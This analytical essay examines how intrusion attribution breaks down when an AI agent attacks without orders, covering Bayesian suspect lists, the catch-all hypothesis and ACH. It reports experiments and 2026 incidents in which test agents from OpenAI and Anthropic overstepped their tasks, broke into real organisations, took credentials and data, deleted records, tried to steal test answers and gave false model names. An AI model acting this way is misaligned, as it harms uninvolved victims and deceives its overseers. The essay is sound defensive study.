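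Analysts who match intrusions to political events need the same four numbers. If summits, elections and disputes fall in half the weeks of a year, about half of all break-ins with no political cause will coincide with one. The port's analyst noticed that talks were due the following month, but she did not ask how often intruders break into ports when no talks are planned.

Politics can still affect an AI agent's timing indirectly. If the dispute over arms shipments was delaying ships, the freight company would have needed more forecasts, and its agent would have had more reason to look for data. In that case, the dispute would have helped cause the break-in, although neither government was involved.

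### Effort and stakes

Investigators tend to assume that a persistent attacker has a serious purpose and perhaps a wealthy sponsor, because people who carry out a long and skilful intrusion must either be paid or care enough to work for nothing. But an AI agent does not get tired of a task, and another attempt usually costs very little.

For *Say Shibboleth* (2026), Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues had AI agents attack decoy servers. One server asked every visitor which AI model it was running and refused names it recognised as false. In a single run, an agent using Grok 4.6 made 123 attempts using 69 different strings. It gave its correct name once, then went back to false ones.

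The Grok agent tried 69 identities, probably just looking for a name the server would accept. An analyst who found them in the logs of a real server might suspect an elaborate deception. Similarly, Heuer observes that people who assume a government is following a single plan tend to interpret its inconsistencies as cunning, when weak leadership or internal bargaining may explain them. The researchers had told the agent to attack, so the run is evidence about how persistent agents can be, but not about why one would attack without orders.

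Heuer also writes that people expect important events to have important causes. A slightly inaccurate forecast seems too small a reason for a breach that alarms a defence ministry. An analyst with this expectation will keep looking until she finds a more serious cause, such as an arms dispute.

Investigators can still infer something from the effort behind an attack, because somebody has to pay for the computing. Thousands of agents running for months would suggest an organisation with a large budget, though that organisation might not know what its agents were doing.

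### Identity and record

Analysts can recognise a hacking group because its members keep the same habits, tools and grudges for years. Lazarus, for example, kept reusing its passwords. An AI model also has habits, but thousands of unrelated customers may be using it at the same time. One agent may have no record of what another agent running the same model did the day before.

Suppose a second company's agent, running the same model, breaks into a naval shipyard. An analyst who recognises the style could attribute this break-in and the one at the port to the same attacker, and infer an interest in naval logistics that neither agent's task involved. Conversely, if the freight company switched to a newer model, its agent's next break-in might look like the work of a different attacker.

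### Do attackers who share a model behave alike?

Conscia claims that two unrelated attackers using the same AI agent against similar networks could leave very similar traces, because the software would reach the same conclusions. If so, tradecraft would be less useful for telling attackers apart. An agent acting without orders might also look like one controlled by a criminal or a spy. Conscia offers no data, but researchers have tested parts of the claim.

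In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) told agents that all ran Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five hacking groups, including Lazarus, Sandworm and Fancy Bear. The agents attacked two practice networks that other AI agents were defending. All ten attacks on the company network succeeded. In eight of them, the attackers took over Velociraptor, a program the defenders used to manage their machines, and sent commands through it. None of the groups' profiles included instructions to do this.

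This partly supports the claim but does not establish what the paper's subtitle calls the "collapse" of attribution from tradecraft. All ten attacks were on the same network, and a program that can control many machines would tempt human intruders too. The attackers also all used one model, so the experiment cannot separate the model's influence from the network's. The lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, which made the agent software they used.

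The instructions also seem to have made a difference. In the successful attacks, between 55 and 80 per cent of the techniques the agents used appeared in the official profile of the group they were imitating. Balassone and colleagues conclude that analysts could mistake the agents for the real groups. Such imitation would also make tradecraft less reliable as evidence, but it requires someone to tell the agent whom to imitate. The percentages do not show that an agent resembled its assigned group more than the other four, because different groups use many of the same techniques.

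The experiment by Pasquini and colleagues is better suited to isolating the model's influence, because they ran 15 models against the same decoys. An agent had to write short texts, such as a log entry or a rollback plan, to get passwords from some of the decoys. A simple classifier identified the right model from the writing alone in 36 to 54 per cent of runs, compared with about 7 per cent for random guessing. Its accuracy fell by at most nine percentage points when it had not seen the agent's type of task before, and by at most four when it had not seen the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools.

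Runs of the same model therefore resemble one another, even when the instructions differ. The resemblance in writing is loose, since the classifier was wrong about half the time or more. Commands may be more distinctive. Pasquini and colleagues mention a system called Trace that used commands to identify the correct model family in 98 per cent of sessions, although with only seven families to choose from and a single attack scenario. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) used actions on a web page to identify which of 14 models was operating the browser, with a score of up to 96 per cent, though those agents were not carrying out attacks.

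All three methods identify the model, not whoever is running it. DeepSeek, for example, is a Chinese company that lets anyone download many of its models, so recognising a DeepSeek model does not show that China was responsible for an attack.

An agent may also misidentify itself. When Pasquini and colleagues combined agents' writing with the names they gave, accuracy rose to between 90 and 92 per cent. But in 32 per cent of runs, agents gave at least one false name without being told to. Against one decoy, 13 of the 15 models claimed at some point to be the same retired Anthropic model. An investigator who believed them would have contacted the wrong company. When told to give a false name, agents did so in 92 per cent of runs.

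It is less clear how much of an operator's own style survives. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether separate attacks by the same attacker could be linked using the wording of messages and the sequence of tools involved. Given one pair of attacks from the same campaign and one unrelated pair, the method scored the related pair higher about 82 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent. This suggests that some habits persist across attacks. However, the attackers were invented, and they attacked AI agents rather than using them to attack others. A person who types one sentence and leaves the rest to an agent would give investigators much less of their own style to compare.

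The research supports a narrower version of Conscia's claim. Tradecraft is probably becoming less useful for distinguishing between users of the same model, but it is still a fairly good guide to which model they used. Identifying the model is useful when no person ordered the attack, because investigators then know which company built the model and might hold relevant records.

Conscia suggests that analysts may come to rely more on victimology, geopolitical context and timing. That may be sensible if a person is directing the agent, but if the agent is acting without orders, this is the evidence most likely to mislead them.

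### Claims, demands and silence

Criminals have to contact a victim or find a buyer to make money, and hacktivists need publicity. Spies generally keep quiet. Investigators can therefore learn about the attacker from what happens after an attack, as they did when nobody tried extortion after the Olympics attack.

An AI agent that has the data for its task may have no reason to contact anyone. At the port, no ransom note arrives and nobody offers the manifests for sale. This is what the analyst would expect from an intelligence service, so the analyst becomes more confident in wrongly blaming one.

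A demand for payment would still show that the attacker wanted money or wanted to appear to. It would not prove that a person had sent it. Accounts of ransom demands are common in the kind of text that developers use to train AI systems, so an agent whose task required money could in principle write such a demand.

### What still holds

Someone at the freight company gave the agent its task, and someone pays for the computers it runs on. Conscia argues that even highly autonomous attacks begin with human intent, because a person defines the objective and selects the target. In the freight company's case, a person defined the objective, but no person selected the target. Investigators can find a human motive, but it explains only why someone wanted a forecast.

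The computers are a better lead. A hosting company has a customer on file, and Conscia points out that an AI provider may be able to see how an account used its model and which tools the agent called. These records could lead investigators to the freight company even if they had no theory of why it would want the manifests. The records would be less useful if the agent had moved to servers it had broken into, because the account holder would then be another victim.

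Because an AI agent is trained on human writing, its methods are mostly familiar. Investigators can still work out how it got in and what it took, as they would with a human intruder.

The table gives an overall judgement, not a measurement, of how well each assumption holds for a non-human attacker. Most of the experiments behind these judgements used agents that researchers had told to attack.

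| Assumption | Outcome | What an analyst might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker serves a country | Fails | A government sponsored the attack |
| The attacker has an employer | Weakened | The employer wanted the break-in |
| Someone identifiable gains | Fails | Whoever gains most is responsible |
| The choice of victim reveals an interest | Weakened | The interest is hostile or political |
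| Timing follows politics or working hours | Weakened | The attack served a political purpose, or a person was at the keyboard |
| Effort is proportionate to the stakes | Fails | A persistent attacker has a powerful sponsor |
| The attacker has a lasting identity and a record | Weakened | Unrelated break-ins by one model are a single campaign |
| Language and habits reveal origin | Weakened | The attacker comes from the country where the model was built |
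| The attacker will claim, demand or sell something | Weakened | Silence means espionage |
| Someone gave the attacker a task | Still holds | That person chose the victim |
| The attacker runs on someone's computers | Still holds | The owner knew about the attack |
| The attacker's methods are familiar | Still holds | A person carried out the attack |

### Three ways to be wrong

An analyst who makes these assumptions about an AI agent can blame a human who happens to have a motive, find no suspect, or dismiss the event as a fault or noise. Her conclusion may depend more on the political situation than on the logs.

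The port has a hostile neighbour, so its analyst blames the neighbour for the break-in. Heuer reports that people are slow to recognise accidents and tend to see plans and coordinated action instead. Further research may only make the analyst more confident, because the neighbour does want the manifests and she will keep finding evidence of this. That evidence is accurate, but it does not connect the neighbour to the break-in.

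If the port's country had no disputes, the analyst might accept that someone had broken in but find nobody with a motive. She would leave the case open under a temporary label. Nothing in her report would be false, so this would be better than accusing a foreign government. But the freight company would not learn what its agent had done, and the agent might break in somewhere else the next time it lacked data.

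The port might also decide that there had been no attack. An agent that repeats a request dozens of times with small variations can look like faulty software, which administrators often see. They would be partly right, because something did go wrong with the freight company's system. But if they treated the incident as only a software fault, they would not change the clerk's password or tell anyone that the manifests had been taken.

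The health investigators in The Dalles made this kind of mistake, as did the analysts who dismissed the South African test site. Physical evidence does not always correct it. Heuer cites Abraham Ben-Zvi's study of five attacks that intelligence agencies failed to foresee. Whenever specific reports of preparations conflicted with the agencies' general assumptions about the enemy, the agencies relied on the assumptions.

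## What happens to the reasoning when the real attacker is not on the list of suspects?

An analyst who starts from familiar assumptions about attackers can weigh every piece of evidence correctly and still become more confident in the wrong suspect, because the usual methods compare only the suspects she has listed. Simple arithmetic shows how this happens and what might alert her to it.

### Bayes' rule

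Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to follow as odds between two suspects, here a state (A) and a criminal group (C), given some evidence (E):

P(A | E) / P(C | E) = [P(A) / P(C)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | C)]

P(A) / P(C) is the prior odds, or how much more probable A was than C before the analyst considered the evidence. The likelihood P(E | A) is how probable the evidence would be if A were responsible. Dividing it by P(E | C) gives the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, on the left.

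People easily confuse a likelihood with a posterior probability. Silence after a theft is very likely if a spy was responsible, but that does not mean a silent intruder is probably a spy.

### A worked example

This case and its numbers are invented. An intruder has copied design files from a company that makes radar parts. The analyst considers three suspects: State A, State B and criminals. State A is in a dispute with the company's country. Based on her experience of similar break-ins, the analyst starts with probabilities of 50 per cent for State A, 45 per cent for criminals and 5 per cent for State B.

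Her motive evidence is that the victim supplies the military and that the break-in began just after the dispute flared up. She estimates the probability of a target and timing like this at 0.6 if State A was the attacker, 0.2 if criminals were, and 0.1 if State B was. The prior odds of State A against criminals are 50 to 45, or 10 to 9. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds become 10 to 3. To include State B, she multiplies each prior by its likelihood, which gives 0.30, 0.09 and 0.005, and divides each result by their total, 0.395. This raises the probability of State A to 76 per cent.

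Then she looks at how the intruder behaved. Commands arrived without a pause for eleven days. Nobody demanded money, and the stolen files are still sitting unopened on a rented server. This is odd for all three suspects, since a state would normally read the files and criminals would try to sell them. She gives this behaviour a likelihood of 0.02 if either state was the attacker and 0.01 if criminals were.

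| Suspect | Prior | Likelihood of motive evidence | Likelihood of behaviour | After motive | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 50% | 0.6 | 0.02 | 76% | 86% |
| Criminals | 45% | 0.2 | 0.01 | 23% | 13% |
| State B | 5% | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1% | 1% |

The probability that State A is the attacker has risen to 86 per cent, although State A would behave like this only one time in fifty. It rises because criminals would behave like this even less often, one time in a hundred, and the three percentages have to add up to 100, so the criminals' loss raises State A's percentage. The arithmetic is correct, provided that, for any given suspect, the behaviour doesn't depend on the motive evidence.

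Now suppose the analyst adds an AI system acting without orders. She gives it 0.2 for the motive evidence, the same as criminals, because it would attack a military supplier during the dispute only by coincidence. She gives it 0.5 for the behaviour, because constant activity and silence would not be odd for an agent, and it may copy many files it never needs. She also has to give it a prior and scale down the other priors so that they all sum to 1.

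| Suspect | AI system not listed | AI system's prior is 2% | AI system's prior is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 86% | 66% | 33% |
| Criminals | 13% | 10% | 5% |
| State B | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| AI system | – | 23% | 61% |

The answer depends heavily on the prior and equally on the 0.5. With these likelihoods, the AI system becomes more likely than not once its prior exceeds about 6.5 per cent. If the analyst had chosen 0.05 instead of 0.5, a prior of 10 per cent would have led to only 14 per cent. She has no long record of such attacks to estimate either number from, so she should not take the 61 per cent as a finding that an AI system was responsible.

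An analyst who weighs motive first may also rule out the AI system before she considers the behaviour. If the system's prior probability is 2 per cent, the motive evidence alone lowers it to about 1 per cent. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence doesn't change the final answer, but an analyst who drops unlikely suspects as she goes would probably drop this one.

The odds of State A against criminals are 20 to 3 in all three columns, so the original comparison was right and adding a suspect did not change it. The analyst mistakenly read 86 per cent as the probability that State A did it. That figure assumes that one of her three suspects did it.

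### The warning sign

She could have noticed a problem before she thought of an AI system. After the motive evidence, the overall probability of the behaviour under her original list was

0.76 × 0.02 + 0.23 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 0.018

or about 1.8 per cent. She would have expected to see something else about 98 times in 100. But this number drops out of the result, because the last step of the calculation is to divide by it.

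A low probability is not always a reason for suspicion. Any particular sequence of ten coin tosses has a probability of 1 in 1,024, but this alone does not show that the coin is unfair. Similarly, an analyst can make an intrusion improbable for every suspect by describing it in enough detail. The 1.8 per cent is more informative because it is the probability of a broad type of behaviour, and her suspects would much more often have behaved differently.

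Even so, false alarms would be common. If 500 intrusions by these suspects resembled this one in target and timing, about nine would show the same odd behaviour. The analyst should treat the number as a reason to look for further suspects, not as evidence that one exists.

The analyst could also go wrong by inventing a suspect to fit the evidence. Michael Lew, in a comment published with *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), imagines a demon that has fixed the results of ten coin tosses. If the demon wanted the sequence that occurred, that sequence had a probability of 1, so no other hypothesis can have a higher likelihood. But somebody could invent a similar demon for each of the other 1,023 sequences, so this one should get a tiny prior probability. An AI system "with whatever goals would produce these logs" is the same kind of hypothesis. The analyst's 0.5 is reasonable only if it is based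 on what is known about AI agents in general.

### Why a zero can never recover

If a suspect's prior probability is zero, no evidence can raise it, because zero times any likelihood is zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised giving a probability of 0 or 1 only to statements that are logically false or true. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 asked the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

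Evidence can raise a very small prior probability, but it can never raise a prior of zero. If the AI system had started at one in a thousand, the evidence in the example would have raised its probability to only 1.4 per cent, but a second set of independent evidence of the same strength would have raised it to 17 per cent and a third to 74 per cent.

An analyst who leaves a suspect off her list in effect gives it a prior of zero, perhaps without deciding to. She can always add the suspect later and start again. Lindley made this point in a debate first published in 1962 and reprinted in *The “catch-all” factor*, saying that if somebody came along tomorrow with a brilliant new hypothesis, "of course we bring it in". Another statistician, Bartlett, complained that the hypothesis would then have a prior of zero one day and something else the next. Lindley replied that it had never been zero,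 because he had kept back a small amount of probability for hypotheses outside his list.

The objection is correct that a missing suspect can be added later. But somebody has to notice that the list needs changing, and a figure of 86 per cent gives them little reason to check. Cromwell's rule also doesn't specify how large the small prior should be, and in the example that choice made the difference between 23 and 61 per cent.

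### The best of a bad lot

Analysts often reason without numbers, accepting whichever hypothesis explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. In 1989 Bas van Fraassen objected that all the available hypotheses may be false, so the winner may be only the best of a bad lot. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), which he co-wrote, argues that people choose only between the explanations they have come up with. Even if the best possible explanation were generally true, they would still need a reason to think that the truth is among those they are considering.

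Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* gives an example of how choosing the best explanation from a list can fail badly when the true one is missing. Someone hears scratching and the patter of little feet in the wall, and her cheese disappears. She has thought of three explanations: an elaborate prank, hallucinations combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of the three, but she would be wrong to believe it happened, because she has not considered that there might be a mouse.

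The philosopher Peter Lipton suggested covering every possibility by comparing a hypothesis with its denial, such as "State A did it" with "State A did not do it". Dellsén answers that a bare denial usually explains nothing. "State A did not do it" does not explain how the files left the network, so almost any accusation would beat it. An analyst who uses probabilities has a similar problem. To work out how likely the odd behaviour is if State A is innocent, she has to average over everyone else who might have done it, including attackers she has not thought of.

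Lipton also argued that people who rank hypotheses reliably must have mostly true background beliefs. Since they reached those beliefs by ranking hypotheses too, the truth must usually have been among the hypotheses they considered. Dellsén objects that people can rank hypotheses correctly on the evidence they have even when that evidence is misleading. Until the 1950s or 1960s, for example, geologists had better evidence for fixed continents than for Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. Lipton's argument is especially weak for AI attackers, because analysts formed their background beliefs by studying people.

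Jonah Schupbach argues that van Fraassen blames the method for the faults of its premises, since any form of reasoning will go wrong if its premises are bad. Dellsén points out that the premises may be good. In the radar case, the intruder did behave oddly, and State A does explain the evidence better than the other two suspects do, but the conclusion that State A did it can still be improbable. A valid deduction could never lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

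The more promising replies change the method. Alan Musgrave proposed accepting the best explanation only if it is also good enough. This rule would probably have stopped the radar analyst, because a suspect who would behave like this only one time in fifty explains the behaviour poorly. Dellsén objects that nobody has worked out what counts as good enough, and the coin example shows why a fixed cut-off would not work.

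Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, allows the inference only when the person making it has justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations. An AI system is probably an easily available explanation by now, so an analyst could not leave it out just because she forgot it. Davey accepts that his condition delays the inference until fairly late in an inquiry. This delay is a problem in attribution, where a government may need an answer within days.

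Dellsén himself would keep the inference but weaken its conclusion, treating the best available explanation only as a working hypothesis to guide further research. This seems the most useful reply for analysts. State A's 86 per cent would then be a good reason to investigate State A first, but not to accuse it. As at the port, though, further research may turn up only more evidence of the suspect's motive.

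None of this means suspect lists are usually bad. In the earlier cases involving human attackers, including JPMorgan and Dyn, the culprits all belonged to familiar types. The objection matters more when the list is more likely to be incomplete, as it is when a new type of attacker has recently appeared.

### Alternatives nobody has thought of

Kyle Stanford, in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), uses the history of science to argue that what van Fraassen says could go wrong regularly does. According to Votsis's review, the book claims that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of their time supported about as well as the theories they held. Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023) explain in *Conceiving the Inconceivable* that the argument extends this record to the present, so a scientist choosing between theories today is probably also missing some that later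 scientists will accept. Stanford writes that human faculties are "not well-suited to exhausting" the serious possibilities (quoted in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*).

Leaving the real attacker off the list is a particular problem for anyone who reasons by elimination. An analyst might rule out criminals because nobody demanded money, rule out State B because it had no interest in the victim, and conclude that State A must be responsible. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* argues that such reasoning is unwarranted when there is reason to expect plausible alternatives that nobody has thought of.

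*Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) discusses critics who reply that individual scientists may miss an alternative without science as a whole missing it. This reply has some force in attribution, since several companies and agencies often study the same attack, as they did after the Winter Olympics. But it works only if these groups think differently. Teams that learned from the same past cases and use the same classes of human attacker may all leave out the same suspect.

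Another reply treats Stanford's argument like the pessimistic induction, which infers from the failure of past theories that present ones will fail too. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don’t know can’t hurt you*, notes that the historical part of Stanford's argument has the same form. A common answer to the pessimistic induction is that parts of the failed theories were right and survived. Similarly, an analyst who names the wrong culprit may still be right about the stolen password, the server and the copied files. Those findings would still be useful to the company's engineers, but they would not help a government that had already accused State A.

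An AI system acting without orders is no longer strictly an unconceived alternative, because the incidents of 2026 made the possibility public. An analyst may still leave it off a particular list of suspects, or consider it and wrongly dismiss it, as the investigators in The Dalles did with deliberate contamination. Stanford's problem applies better to details such as the system's goal, which analysts may not have thought of even if they know that an AI system could be responsible.

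### Keeping some probability for "something else"

The obvious remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis that the attacker is someone or something not on the list, and to reserve some probability for it. This lets the analyst follow Cromwell's rule without naming every possible attacker. When she thinks of a new suspect, she can take its prior out of the catch-all without changing the other suspects' priors.

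Including a catch-all on the list of suspects also makes the analyst examine the question itself. In the 1962 debate, the statistician Leonard Savage gave the example of asking for the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. Any temperature seems to be a possible answer, but californium might turn straight into gas, or soften gradually as glass does, in which case it has no melting point. A minister who asks "Which state did this?" has likewise assumed that a state did it. The catch-all lets the analyst answer that perhaps no state did.

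Savage recommended the catch-all but admitted that the probability of any particular evidence, given only "something else", would be "particularly vague". George Barnard, another statistician in the debate, thought this was a fatal flaw. He said nobody knows the probability that a penny comes up heads given the hypothesis "something else".

In the radar case, if the analyst gives the catch-all a prior of 10 per cent, its final probability depends heavily on how likely she thinks an unlisted attacker would be to produce the evidence. If she assumes it would do so as often as her listed suspects, the probability stays at 10 per cent. If she gives it the same likelihoods as the AI system, the probability rises to 61 per cent, but then she has really been thinking of an AI system. If she assumes it would hardly ever produce such evidence, the probability falls below 1 per cent. The description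 "someone or something else" gives her no basis for choosing between these assumptions.

Savage thought the catch-all would work if one could honestly regard "something else" as rather improbable. It is therefore least useful when the list of suspects may well be incomplete, even though that is when it is most needed.

The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 including the catch-all but giving it no number. The analyst's other percentages are then conditional on her list. Lindley saw no problem with this, because all probabilities are conditional on something. Barnard answered that conditional probabilities from different lists are not comparable. If the radar analyst reports 86 per cent from a list of three suspects, and a colleague reports 86 per cent in another case from a list of ten, a minister should not treat the two figures alike. A third statistician, E. S. Pearson, joked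 that people know at the start that their probabilities are conditional but forget it when they reach the answer.

An honest report would therefore say that State A is 86 per cent likely to be responsible if the attacker is one of the three named suspects, and that all three are poor explanations of the behaviour. The report can say both without estimating the probability that the attacker is someone else, though a minister may remember only the 86 per cent.

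### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have a well-known procedure for making analysts take alternatives seriously. Heuer, whose work on mirror-imaging came up earlier, designed it and called it Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). As he describes it in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, most analysts pick the answer that seems likeliest, check whether the evidence supports it, and stop if it does. They overlook how much of the same evidence would support another answer. ACH has eight steps:

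1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with a group of people who have different perspectives.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each, including one's own assumptions and anything that is missing but ought to be there.
3. Draw a table with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
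4. Reconsider the hypotheses, and delete evidence that does not help to distinguish between them.
5. Take one hypothesis at a time and try to disprove it. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the likeliest.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items that might be wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the favourite.
8. Say in advance which future observations would suggest a different conclusion.

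ACH is good at exposing weak arguments from motive. If the radar analyst writes down "State A wants radar designs" as an assumption, she can ask how much of her conclusion depends on it. In another chapter, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer singles out assumptions about what is in another country's national interest as especially critical.

Heuer also distinguishes unproven hypotheses, which have no evidence for them, from disproved ones, which have evidence against them, and he would keep the unproven ones. Before writing that there is no evidence for something, an analyst should ask whether she could expect to see any. In 1998, American intelligence agencies reported no indication that India would soon test a nuclear weapon, and India then tested one. Heuer argues that ACH would have made them consider that India was hiding its preparations. That is easier to say in hindsight, but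 it is still useful to ask whether any evidence would be visible. If the radar analyst would not recognise the traces of an AI agent, her failure to find any is only weak evidence that no AI agent was involved.

ACH is much less useful if the AI system is not on the list. In the radar analyst's table, the odd behaviour gets a minus under State A, criminals and State B. Because it barely distinguishes between them, in step 4 she moves it from the table to a separate list. This removes her best clue that a suspect is missing. If she added a column for an AI system, the same evidence would become the most useful row in the table.

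Step 4 also tells the analyst to ask whether she should add any hypotheses, so she might catch the problem there if she is careful. She has a better chance if she writes a probability in each cell, an option Heuer mentions in step 3, because a row of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.02 is more alarming than a row of three minus signs.

Still, somebody has to think of the new hypothesis before it can be added as a column. Heuer cites research by Charles Gettys and colleagues which found that people are rather poor at thinking of all the possibilities. He acknowledges that nobody can reach the right answer if it was never among the hypotheses, and he does not guarantee that ACH will produce a correct one. He recommends brainstorming in a varied group, which may work but depends on who is in the group.

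Experiments have not shown that the rest of the procedure works well either. Researchers randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to be trained in ACH and use it or to work as they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a detained man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him, such as the language he spoke. Those using ACH were no more accurate, and perhaps slightly less so, and their probabilities were less consistent with one another. This was an imperfect test of ACH, though, because four-fifths of the analysts who worked as they liked drew up a similar table anyway, and most of those using ACH ignored the instruction to count only the evidence against each hypothesis.

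Another experiment tested the version of ACH that the British government taught its analysts and found no statistically significant reduction in confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In a third experiment, 191 law students judged a suspect's guilt. ACH made no difference to their estimates, but only about one in three of the students assigned to the method said they had used the table.

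The analysts in the tribe experiment knew that the man belonged to one of the four tribes, so the experiment did not test how well ACH works when the correct hypothesis is missing. To test that, researchers would have to leave the man's real tribe off the list and see how many analysts noticed that none of the listed tribes fitted.

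## Whom did defenders suspect when AI agents broke into real systems in 2026?

Nobody seems to have run that experiment, but several organisations faced a similar situation in 2026. AI agents broke into their systems without being told to, and few investigators would have suspected such an attacker. One victim, the AI company Hugging Face, noticed the intruder and tried to work out what it was. At least two others did not notice, and an Australian government agency probably didn't either. They learned of the break-ins from the company that had run the agent.

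Most of the agents were taking cybersecurity tests, so people had told them to break into something. They count as non-human attackers because nobody had told them to break into the organisations they reached. The Australian case is the clearest because that agent was given a research task that did not involve an attack.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, an intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that made the company's servers run the intruder's code. The intruder then collected passwords and access keys and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company's own monitoring caught the break-in. A language model sorts the company's security alerts, and several alerts together pointed to an intruder.

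The investigators soon recognised the attacker as an "autonomous AI agent system" that had taken many thousands of separate actions across a swarm of short-lived computing environments. Its software looked to them like a tool for security research. They therefore did not attribute the amount of activity to a large team of people, but they did have to separate the real damage from what they called decoy activity.

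Hugging Face did not know which AI model the agents used, but named two possibilities. It could have been a jailbroken hosted model, meaning a commercial model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its restrictions, or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Both possibilities suggest that a person wanted an AI system to carry out an attack and had found one that would.

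The agents were in fact running inside OpenAI, which was testing two of its own models with reduced safeguards. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers with its safeguards in place. The other was an unreleased research model, which was responsible for much of the activity. OpenAI had not needed to jailbreak either model, and neither was open-weight, so the true explanation was missing from Hugging Face's list, as it was from the radar analyst's. The omission did little harm, because Hugging Face did not choose between its two explanations or name a culprit. It reported the break-in to law enforcement and kept investigating.

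Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, assumed that people were behind the attack. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes him on 20 July, the day before OpenAI came forward. He believed that the company had caught the attack before "the initiating humans were put in the loop". Forlini also writes that, according to Hugging Face's analysis, no human had started the attack. That claim goes further than the company's notice, which attributes the whole intrusion to agents but leaves open whether somebody had sent them. Delangue's own words are probably better evidence of what the company thought than Forlini's summary.

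His assumption was reasonable. Earlier that month, as Forlini reports, the security company Sysdig had described a ransomware attack carried out entirely by an AI agent, presumably for somebody who hoped to collect the ransom. An analyst in mid-July 2026 knew of people who used agents to attack, but had hardly any public examples of agents that attacked without orders. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) noted on 20 July that Hugging Face had not publicly attributed the breach to anyone.

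### How the two investigations met

By then OpenAI had already asked Hugging Face about the break-in, not knowing that its own agents were responsible. According to its technical report, OpenAI made contact as an ordinary customer on 17 July to find out whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. Willison (2026) gives the date as 16 July in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on a conference talk by OpenAI.

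On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its internal research systems. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and at first saw no connection with Hugging Face. They then identified an account on an outside storage service where the agents had been keeping files. (OpenAI names the service's operator only as "Organization 1".) Some of the files contained Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July.

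Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, five days after Hugging Face's notice and eight days after the intruder's last recorded action.

Two organisations made this identification by comparing their separate records and finding the same technical traces. Motive played no part in it. The credentials alone would have been weaker evidence, because the agents had found some of them on the public internet, where another intruder could have found them too. A second intruder is much less likely to have also used the same storage account and left the name of an OpenAI server.

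Hugging Face had the server name in its own evidence, but it is unclear when its investigators found it or what they made of it before OpenAI called. They would have been right not to accuse OpenAI on that basis. Attackers can use servers they have broken into, so OpenAI could easily have been another victim.

Other traces did lead to bystanders. The agents had taken over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and they ran the attack from there. An investigator who stopped at that machine would have blamed the customer, but Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from it. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, in which Hugging Face concludes that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. Hugging Face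 published this conclusion after OpenAI had identified the agents and the test, so the reconstruction does not show that investigators could have identified OpenAI from the motive.

The companies' first public accounts differed. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI described entry through stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. OpenAI's later report includes both, so each company had probably described part of the same attack.

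The Record also doubted whether OpenAI would have identified the attack if Hugging Face had been unable to analyse it. The major commercial AI models had refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers. OpenAI's account suggests that it might have identified the attack anyway. The alert on 19 July came from activity inside OpenAI that was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, and the stored credentials would still have given OpenAI a reason to contact Hugging Face. But Hugging Face could confirm the match the same day only because it had already investigated the attack.

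### Anthropic's test runs

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company started on 23 July and reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into a real organisation. In each of these tests, Claude had to find a piece of secret information on another machine, and Anthropic had told it that the exercise was a simulation.

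Anthropic already had a nearly complete record of what the attacker had done, including its written reasoning, so it had to find and warn the victims rather than identify the attacker. It notified the three organisations on 27 July.

One victim had a website under the same name as a target company invented by the firm that built the test. In four separate runs, Claude had trouble reaching the invented company, found the real one and attacked it. It took credentials, got into a database and obtained several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic adds in a later post that Claude had also deleted records.

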